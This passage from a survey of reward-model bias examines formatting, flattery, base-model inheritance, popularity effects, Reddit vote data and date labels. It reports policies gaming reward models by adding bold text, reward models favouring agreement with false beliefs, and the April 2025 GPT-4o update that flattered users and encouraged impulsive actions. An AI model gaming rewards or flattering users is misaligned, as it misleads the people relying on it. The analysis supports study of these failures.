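Training a policy then magnified the preference. The researchers took a chat model that already used a lot of bold text and lists, and trained it with DPO on responses ranked by their reward models. Afterwards it used both formats more often, even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data. In a separate comparison, policies that repeatedly generated new responses and learned from their scores became more biased than policies that learned from one fixed set. One round of the repeated method, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as the fixed method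 with 60,000. Adding bold text is easier than improving an answer, so a policy that is repeatedly trained to increase its reward will tend to learn to add bold text.

### Removing a taste that people share

Developers can try to remove such preferences from a reward model, but the result depends on whether people share them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained the reward model on the new pairs, so the feature appeared only in losing answers. With 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

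Almost all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, both of which people disliked. Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's taste and the remedy pushed them away from it. It also rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

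Language-model judges chose the more flattering version in 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, so they exaggerated any preference people have for flattery. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a mistaken belief. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for a significant portion of the prompts. A reward model that matches people on mild flattery can therefore still reward agreement with a false belief.

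Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and people preferred longer answers, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also preferred emojis and links, which people did not. Replacing human raters with a language-model judge may therefore introduce preferences that none of the raters had. In Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test mostly rejected padded answers. People seem to like longer answers when the extra length adds content, but the reward models often failed to distinguish these answers from padded ones.

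When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became less accurate. A better method gave each response two scores, one for quality and one for format, and trained their sum to predict raters' choices. An extra training term encouraged the format score to rise or fall with the number of list items or bold words, and discouraged the quality score from doing so. In tests on pairs that differed only in format, preference for lists fell from 92.5% to about 54%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed roughly the same.

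Correcting one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, and found that it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5% before retraining. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general risk, because reward models rely on several correlated features and a policy can exploit whichever ones remain. A remedy can also look better than it is because it adds training data. In a study by He and colleagues, targeted examples raised one reward model's accuracy on a test of such exploits from 70.2% to 78.7%, but an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%.

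Developers can correct a reward model's bias toward vague answers by checking it against human choices. But people share its bias toward lists, so to correct that, developers would need another measure of quality, such as a test of how much readers understand or remember.

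## Reward models that favour familiar model styles

Reward models sometimes favour answers that raters dislike, such as vague ones, so not all of their preferences can come from raters. A preference for familiar styles could also come from the language model that the reward model was built on, or from the models that wrote the answers the raters compared. Separating these sources requires comparing reward models that differ in only one of them.

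### Leaning towards the base model's own answers

While developing *RewardBench 2*, a successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models. They started from several language models, including Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and Alibaba's open Qwen models, and used two collections of preference data. They then tested whether reward models favour answers by the language model they started from. The reward models scored answers from eight language models to each of 977 prompts, and the researchers converted the scores into ranks because reward models use different scales.

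The eight models' answers differed in quality, which the researchers could not control for, so they compared reward models with one another. If Tulu's answers were the best, every reward model should rank them highly. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than those built on Llama or Qwen did, and the Llama and Qwen groups also favoured their own families. The preference was slight but statistically significant.

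The preference data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did, which is unsurprising because Tulu's data include answers that Tulu wrote. Reward models trained on the same data still leaned towards their base models.

This design cancels only the quality differences that all the reward models detect equally well. If Qwen often makes a certain algebra mistake, a Qwen-based reward model may fail to penalise it and rank Qwen's answers too high, even if it has no preference for their style. The lean also doesn't have to come from pretraining. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet the reward models built on them leaned in different directions.

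Ancestry mattered more when Malik and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy. They started from a fine-tuned Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models with the same ancestry, trained on similar prompts, raised its score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better on the benchmark and at picking the best of 16 ready-made answers, but the policies trained on them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. *One Bias After Another* suggests that a preference for particular model styles may explain part of this gap. For instance, a policy could earn reward by imitating another model's phrasing without improving its answers.

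### Values that come with the base model

Christian and colleagues studied inheritance in more detail by scoring every token as a one-word answer. The ten reward models they had tested for a bias towards common words also differed in which values they favoured. The researchers used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

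When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

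The reversal suggests that the models associate these words with good or bad things and do not just score familiar words highly. The results for moral words were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best or the worst thing, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both questions. Because these differences did not depend on the question, they look more like an effect of familiarity with the words, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

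They then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. Of the agency and communion nouns, 82 were single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probabilities to the agency nouns as answers to positive questions, and Gemma 2 2B to the communion nouns. This pattern appeared in both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions.

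The formula for the optimal policy also allows a comparison of two language models as if one had been produced from the other by training on a reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(policy(y given x) / starting model(y given x)) + constant

With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the policy, this log ratio is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. It can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a 50% probability under Llama and 10% under Gemma scores 0.3 × log 5, or about 0.48. A code fragment with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

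"Freedom" had the highest weighted score of any token, 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally widened with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten published reward models came from different developers and used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference data with the same settings. They trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

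Preference training narrowed the gap between the two Skywork reward models over the first 4,000 steps, but the remaining gap stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578 steps. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the number did. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. Qwen-based reward models leaned towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate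 text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The experiment provides the clearest evidence that a reward model's scores depend on its starting network, because the two networks learned from identical human judgements. But the results may overstate how long this influence lasts, for two reasons. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the original network stayed largely intact. Ordinary preference data also contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so training put little direct pressure on those scores to change.

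### Well-known wrong answers

A reward model can inherit a popularity bias only if the model it starts from already gives well-known things too much weight. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this, using multiple-choice questions, in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They studied language models' answers, not reward models' scores, so their results bear only on what a reward model might inherit.

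The researchers took 12,210 questions from four collections, had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each, and measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. Page views are a reasonable stand-in for familiarity, since their rank correlation with the probabilities that 22 open language models gave the same names averaged 0.70. They then made several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions from MuSiQue, one of the four collections.

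| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular | All wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Abdallah and colleagues instead emphasise the correlation between being correct and the popularity of the chosen option, which averaged −0.86 across the 22 models when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one. But the design guarantees a negative correlation, because the right answer is always the least popular option. If all the correct choices were less popular than all the mistakes, a model with accuracy A would have a rank correlation of −√(3A(1 − A)). That is −0.75 for a model guessing at random and −0.85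 for one with the 42% accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, whose actual correlation was −0.87.

The same problem affects the finding that 99.8% of mistakes in this condition went to an option more popular than the truth, since no other kind of mistake was possible. It also undermines the claim that training on human preferences does not help. The researchers make this claim because Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral trained on preferences, both had correlations of −0.87.

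Accuracy across conditions is better evidence. It hardly changed for the four open models in the table, and Gemma did slightly better against popular wrong options. The researchers suggest that a famous but irrelevant name can be easier to rule out than an obscure, plausible one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, scored about seven points lower against popular wrong options and about nine points higher when the wrong options were less popular than the correct answer. This suggests that popularity influences these two models, but some of the effect may be due to plausibility, because GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible.

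The condition with less popular wrong options may also be weaker than it looks, because the researchers reused the version with random wrong options when they could not find enough less popular ones. This may have happened often, since half of the right answers in MuSiQue had a popularity of about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. Across models, 11% of choices were correct, 34% went to the popular name, and the other 55% went to the two obscure names, or about 27% each on average. Models therefore chose the popular name roughly a quarter more often than an obscure one. This is a modest preference, and the popular name may also have been the most plausible of the three.

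A correction that lowers the probability of popular options raised accuracy by as much as 54 points. Most of that gain came from questions where the right answer was always the least popular, so always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100% on them. A more useful test would have reward models score each option as a complete answer and check whether they rank the right one first less often when the wrong ones are well known.

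### Styles that earn higher rewards

Preference data can also make a style familiar to a reward model, and Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the answers in widely used datasets. The measure of style in *One Bias After Another* starts with how probable a response is under a language model m:

s(m) = log-probability of the response under m / length of the response in bytes

Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. The researchers calculated s for ten language models and defined the response's relative likelihood under m as

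Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models

Model-style sensitivity is the rank correlation between a response's reward and its relative likelihood under a language model, calculated over 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts. For example, if a response has an average log-likelihood of −0.20 per byte under Qwen2.5 7B and the median for the others is −0.25, its relative likelihood is 0.05. The table shows model-style sensitivity for the five reward models and four of the ten language models.

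| Reward model (base in brackets) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The correlations' absolute values averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 across all ten language models. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in reward ranks associated with a model's style, which is about 1% on average. The researchers put this share at 4% to 16% for individual models, but their largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

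Inheritance from base models explains little of this pattern. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, though none was built on it. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models were trained the same way on different bases, yet their correlations with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were nearly identical. The smallest Skywork model had a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with its own base, Qwen3 0.6B.

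Over-representation in preference data is a better explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAssistant released the DeBERTa reward model in 2023, and Qwen2.5 did not appear until September 2024, so the reward model cannot have learned Qwen2.5's style from its training data. It may have learned to favour an older style that Qwen2.5 shares. Or text to which a newer model assigns a higher probability than older models do may be better. The study did not hold quality fixed, so it cannot rule this out.

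The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, although a reward model's scores are only comparable within a prompt. If a reward model gives higher scores to all answers about programming, and Qwen2.5 7B is relatively good at predicting text about programming, the two will correlate even if the reward model scores all answers to the same question equally. The researchers make a similar objection to another group's correction for length bias, which removed the correlation across prompts but not within them. Subtracting each prompt's average from both quantities would fix this.

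The same researchers reduced other biases, such as those towards length and position, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of a response. They argue that such a simple correction cannot work for model style, because style is too entangled with content.

### Calibrating rewards by model

Another way to correct for style is to look at which model wrote the answer. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had five reward models score answers from many language models to 805 questions, and compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena votes. The two generally rose together, but some language models scored far higher than their ratings warranted. The clearest case was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained further with a preference method called SimPO. Some reward models scored it above much stronger models.

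To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared two probabilities that the overrated model would beat a reference model, GPT-4o mini. One comes from the Elo ratings:

P(Elo) = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference rating − model's rating) / 400))

The other, P(reward), is the average Bradley–Terry probability implied by the reward scores. The mismatch degree is then

|P(reward) − P(Elo)| / max(P(Elo), 1 − P(Elo))

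A model rated 50 points below the reference should win about 43% of the time. If the reward scores imply an 80% win rate, the mismatch degree is 0.37 / 0.57, or about 0.65. For the SimPO model, the mismatch degree ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models.

The correction adds a constant to all of the overrated model's scores so that the two probabilities match. If the reward gap in the example were the same for every prompt, it would be log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. For the probabilities to match, the gap would need to be log(0.43 / 0.57), or −0.28, so the constant would be −1.67. Zhu and colleagues had both language models answer 20,000 prompts, used the corrected scores to decide which answer won, and trained the reward model further on these results.

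RM-Bench tests whether reward models resist misleading style. Training with corrected scores raised the Skywork reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%, while the same training with uncorrected scores raised it only to 68.9%. Averaged over all question types, Skywork gained 1.6 points and the five reward models gained 0.74 on average, though the one with the smallest mismatch lost 0.3. Corrected scores also agreed better with Elo ratings for two language models that the researchers had left out of the calibration.

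None of the five reward models was built on Gemma, so a shared base model cannot explain why they overrated the SimPO model. Preference training seems to be a better explanation. The Skywork reward model's mismatch degree was 0.155 for the ordinary chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 0.639 for the SimPO version. The researchers note that the overrated models had all gone through preference training, often on data labelled by language models. Such training may teach a policy to produce features that many reward models overvalue, whether or not those features are familiar.

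Calibration uses Elo ratings as a measure of quality, so the corrected reward model may copy any bias that Chatbot Arena voters share. The constant also lowers the scores of the overrated model's best answers as much as those of its worst, and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena may not reflect its ability on the calibration prompts. The method also needs a rating for each model, and many of the 228 language models with published answers to the 805 questions have never appeared on Chatbot Arena.

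Researchers could distinguish the remaining explanations by training a reward model from each of several base models on each of several preference datasets, with each dataset dominated by answers from a different model family. They would then compare the reward models' scores for new answers that people had rated equally good. If the bias is inherited from the base model, each reward model should favour its base's style whatever the data. If it comes from models that are over-represented in the data, the favoured style should change with the dataset. If the apparent bias reflects real differences in quality, it should disappear among equally good answers. Malik and colleagues varied both the base model and the data, but had no human ratings of the answers.

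## Upvotes and thumbs as training data

Most preference data come from raters who see two answers side by side, so both answers get the same exposure. With forum votes and thumbs, nobody controls how many readers see a comment before the voting ends, and only some of those readers vote. These records resemble a recommender's click logs and have the same distortions unless a developer corrects for exposure.

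### From votes to pairs

Human comparisons are expensive, and public websites hold millions of votes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) therefore trained reward models first on votes and then on much smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as judging summaries. The first stage used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism.

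On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes won. On StackExchange, the researchers gave each answer a score:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. Each question supplied a pair of answers with different scores, and the higher-scoring one was labelled better. An answer with 20 upvotes scores 4 and one with 31 scores 5, so the two tie if the asker accepted the first. Acceptance therefore counts about as much as doubling the votes. Rounding excludes many pairs with similar vote totals. For example, answers with 23 and 40 upvotes both score 5 and cannot be paired, but answers with 89 and 90 can because they fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

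The formula does not account for exposure. If eight times as many people see one of two equally good answers, it gets about eight times the votes and a score about 3 points higher. The paper describes no adjustment for posting time.

Two results from Askell and colleagues suggest that rankings by votes are an awkward guide to quality. Reward models adapted better to new tasks when the researchers first trained them only to label the winning answer "good" and the losing one "bad". After 500 further pairs, these models were about five percentage points more accurate than models that had learned the rankings directly. The researchers suspect that a model often has to unlearn the rankings later. Training on the pairs alone also transferred poorly until the researchers had the model learn to predict the winning text as well. They hypothesize that the pairs alone teach "trivial" features such as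 length and token frequencies. They did not test this, but if they are right, such pairs could be another source of the preference for common words in single-word scores.

### The timestamp rule

Researchers at Stanford tried to account for differences in exposure when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). It contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments replying to the same question, drawn from 18 forums covering subjects such as cooking, law and physics. A comment's score on Reddit is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so an early comment's higher score is weak evidence that readers liked it more. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the later comment scored higher despite having had less time to collect votes.

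In this example, a question goes up at 9:00 and draws 100 readers an hour until 19:00. Comment B appears at 10:00 and comment A at 14:00. If every reader sees all the comments posted so far, 900 people see B and 500 see A. The table leaves out downvotes and uses an assumed upvote rate of 10% for B.

| Readers who upvote A | Votes for B | Votes for A | Winner by raw votes | Timestamp rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
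| 10% | 90 | 50 | B | Drops the pair |
| 15% | 90 | 75 | B | Drops the pair |
| 20% | 90 | 100 | A | Keeps it, A wins |

Raw votes give the wrong answer in the first two rows. The timestamp rule avoids both errors, but it discards the second pair, even though readers preferred A. A wins only if more than 18% of its readers upvote it, nearly twice B's rate. The rule would also drop the pair if readers preferred B, because an early comment can never win.

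The dataset's documentation page describes the rule inconsistently. The introduction gives the reasoning above, and the definition of the field for the time between the two comments also treats the winner as the later one. But the first selection criterion requires that the winner "was written no later than" the loser. That criterion is probably mistaken, because a dataset built that way would consist of the pairs that give the weakest evidence of preference. Each row includes both posting times, so a developer can check the order before training.

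The rule also assumes that the earlier comment had at least as many readers. It was available for longer, but Reddit usually puts high-scoring comments near the top, so when a later comment pulls ahead, part of its final lead may come from its position.

### Learning to sound late

The rule may lead reward models to favor signs that a comment was posted late, though this is an inference from the design, not a published finding. The winner is always the later comment, so text that corrects earlier replies, thanks other commenters or points out what everyone has missed can help identify the winner. A reward model can learn to treat such text as a sign of quality even if it never sees the posting times.

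The effect could be large. Suppose 10% of later comments and 2% of earlier ones mention other replies, regardless of quality. In pairs where only one comment does so, it is the later one about 84% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that learned this pattern would give such comments about 1.7 extra points of reward, which would be a recency bias on a scale of hours. Training on raw votes would instead reward whatever is typical of quick replies.

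Accuracy on SHP's test set cannot reveal the problem, because the test pairs follow the same rule as the training pairs. The larger of the two reward models that Stanford released picks the preferred comment 72.8% of the time, and some of that accuracy may come from recognising the later comment. Favouring later comments may be partly justified, since someone who has read the other replies may well write a better one. A developer could test for the bias by checking whether the model scores the later comment higher in pairs that independent raters consider equally good.

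Other researchers use SHP's vote counts as well as its labels. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, point out that ordinary training treats a win by 101 votes to 9 the same as a win by 15 to 14. They replace the label with an estimate of how likely people are to prefer the first comment:

(v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

Here v1 and v2 are the two vote counts, and the constant c pulls the estimate towards 50% when there are few votes. With c at 1, the estimate is 91% for 101 votes to 9 and 52% for 15 to 14. With these estimates added to DPO, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters beat its starting version in 51.8% of automatic comparisons, up from 42.1% with ordinary DPO. For a smaller model, the gain was within the margin of error.

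The formula treats every vote as a choice between the two comments, but a Reddit user can upvote both, and many users see only one. In the third row of the table above, the formula gives A a 53% chance of being preferred. If readers judged the comments independently at the rates shown, 69% of those who upvoted only one would have chosen A. The timestamp rule correctly identifies A as the preferred comment, but B's four extra hours still affect the margin.

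### How much votes measure

Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) report in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* that early comments gain more votes than their longer availability would predict. They analysed 3.16 million comments on 96,123 posts in Reddit's mental-health forums and compared the real votes with a simulation in which voters arrive at a steady rate and pick at random among the comments available. Real votes favoured the first 30% of comments more strongly than simulated votes did. They suggest that voters pay most attention to the comments at the top, which tend to be the earlier ones. However, the simulation may understate the effect of availability. If most readers arrive soon after a post goes up, early comments would collect extra votes even if position did not matter.

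The researchers also had GPT-4 rate every comment on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and clarity. Comments from the first half hour received lower ratings than those from the next half hour, and the correlation between a comment's rank by votes and its rating had a magnitude of only 0.08. Comments in the top tenth by votes were rated slightly lower than those in the next tenth. Reddit breaks ties in favour of the older comment, and this dip disappeared when the researchers broke them at random instead. GPT-4 may judge emotional support differently from the people who asked for help, so the weak correlation could reflect errors in the ratings as well as in the votes.

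Independent human choices provide a better check. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, reanalysed a game in which people picked the one they preferred from two Reddit images. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet players chose the one with the higher net score only about 57% to 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.3.

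Taste in pictures varies, so even a perfect measure of average preference would often fail to predict one person's choice. Resnick and colleagues therefore asked how many people one would have to poll to predict another person's choice as well as Reddit's votes did. The answer was 2.39, so the votes were less informative than a poll of three people. That figure assumes an ideal way of combining the poll's answers. Using the poll's percentages directly as the forecast requires about 11 people, because a poll of one or two often gives a false impression of certainty.

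*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) offers more favorable evidence on votes as a measure of quality. Stoddard recorded votes on articles on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology site, every ten minutes for about two weeks. He then estimated how many votes each article would have received if the same number of people had seen every article. By this measure, the most popular articles were probably the best. But the measure is still based on votes, so it would count a taste that all voters share as quality.

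Stoddard also found that luck can greatly affect how many votes an article gets. He compared Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended mostly on which other articles were in the ranking at the time. Articles that began on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 and 4 for those that began on the second and third pages. A reward model trained on the raw totals would learn to prefer articles that happened to start higher.

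### Votes that attract votes

Besides exposure, an item's current score can affect how people vote, since they can usually see it before voting. Muchnik et al. tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments one fake upvote and others one fake downvote, and left the rest alone. Because they chose the comments at random, the groups should have been equally good on average.

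According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than if the researchers had left it alone. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Fake downvotes attracted further downvotes, but other readers added upvotes to correct the ratings, and the two effects cancelled out. The herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT or general news.

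The fake votes changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so at least part of their effect was a change of opinion. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary by one of the researchers (Taylor, 2013), reports little evidence that they worked by drawing in people who upvote most things.

The effect differed on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and checked the scores four days later.

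| Random vote | Effect on posts' final scores | Effect on comments' final scores |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +11.0% | No significant change in the average |
| One downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

Some of their other tests did detect a difference for comments with an extra upvote, and the averages are unstable because a few items get very high scores. Reddit also sorts comments by score, so a downvote can push a comment out of sight. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments only by time, so the extra votes there must have come mainly from people seeing the score. The Reddit experiment cannot separate this social influence from the effect of position.

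The timestamp rule does not remove social influence. A late comment that gets two quick upvotes may attract more, overtake an earlier comment and enter SHP as the better answer. Stanford acknowledges on the card that public scores influence voters, and that a model trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the scores. It also suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. This would help because an average 25% boost from one early vote could easily decide a close contest but would rarely double a score.

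### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

Thumbs in a chat product avoid this problem because users do not see how other people rated a response, but they can still mislead a developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

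OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

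Adding a thumbs signal can make a model more agreeable even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable reply 0.5 below a candid one, the thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher, and the two replies were equally likely before training. With the primary signal alone and a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the agreeable reply less than 1% of the time. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.6 changes the gap from −0.5 to +0.1, and the agreeable reply rises to about 73%. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example only illustrates how sharply an added signal can change a model's replies.

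OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and by which responses users prefer, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on those measures.

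The episode shows that approval from real users can reward behaviour that the developer, and later many users, consider harmful. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, raters judging other people's conversations were evenly split on flattery. ChatGPT users who press thumbs up are usually rating responses to their own ideas, which may make agreement more attractive. Users also choose which responses to rate, so thumbs data can have the same kind of gaps as film ratings.

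OpenAI changed its use of thumbs, memory and fresher data in the same update, so the update is not good evidence of how much thumbs alone contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time. The update is not evidence of popularity bias either, because users approved of replies because they agreed with them, not because the replies were common or liked by other people. Nor is it evidence of recency bias, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the fresher data made the model favour newer content.

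### What readers upvote and what a search system selects

Votes can also influence what people read when a system summarises the forum. Reddit Answers, an AI search feature, finds relevant Reddit discussions and writes a single answer that quotes some of the comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each and collected the 14.68 million comments in the discussions it retrieved. They compared the comments it quoted with others in the same discussion.

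The selected comments had a median score percentile of 0.91 within their discussion, compared with 0.45 for the rest. They appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. In a model that accounts for several features, comments one standard deviation higher in score percentile had nearly three times the odds of selection, and earlier comments were more likely to be selected even at the same score. Only 0.5% of selected comments had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments.

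High-scoring comments may simply answer the question better, so the researchers also measured the language of each comment and related it separately to readers' votes and to the system's selections.

| Language of the comment | Readers' votes | Selection by Reddit Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | More votes | More likely |
| Personal experience | Fewer votes | Less likely |
| Positive emotion | Fewer votes | Less likely |
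| Negative emotion | Slightly more votes | No clear difference |
| Toxic | Slightly more votes | No clear difference overall, less likely at equal visibility |

The system's preferences mostly match the voters', but they do not come only from the votes. Differences in score, position and timing account for about 37% of its tendency to pass over personal experience, so most of that tendency would remain if votes had no influence. The extra votes that toxic comments receive seem to offset the system's own tendency to avoid quoting them.

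The audit also includes a test that comes closer to holding relevance fixed. The researchers derived each question from a real Reddit post, which was therefore certain to be relevant, and checked whether the system found that post. It did for 35.7% of the questions from large forums and 42.6% of those from small ones. When a post's score was about 2.7 times as high, the odds that the system found it were 24% higher in large forums and 16% higher in small ones. Part of this association could still be due to quality, because a clearly written post may attract more votes and also be easier to find. Reddit could test this by hiding the scores from the system for a random sample of posts and checking whether it still finds the popular ones more often.

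## Date labels and ageing preference data

Recency can distort a reward model's scores through the dates on its input text or the age of the votes it was trained on. The simplest way to test the effect of dates is to change only the date on a text and compare the scores.

### Swapping the dates on two answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how date labels affect six language-model judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations that Reddit users wrote for each other, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They told each judge that one text in a pair "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. Since only the labels changed, a judge that ignored the dates would pick the same text both times.

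The researchers measured how much more often a judge picked the first text when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72% of the time with the newer label and 42% with the older one, a shift of 30 points. Averaged over both rounds, the explanation labelled 2025 won 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.62. The table shows the shifts for five of the judges and how often their written reasons mentioned the date.

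| Judge | Shift, explanations | Shift, stories | Mentioned date, explanations | Mentioned date, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 | 0% | 1% |
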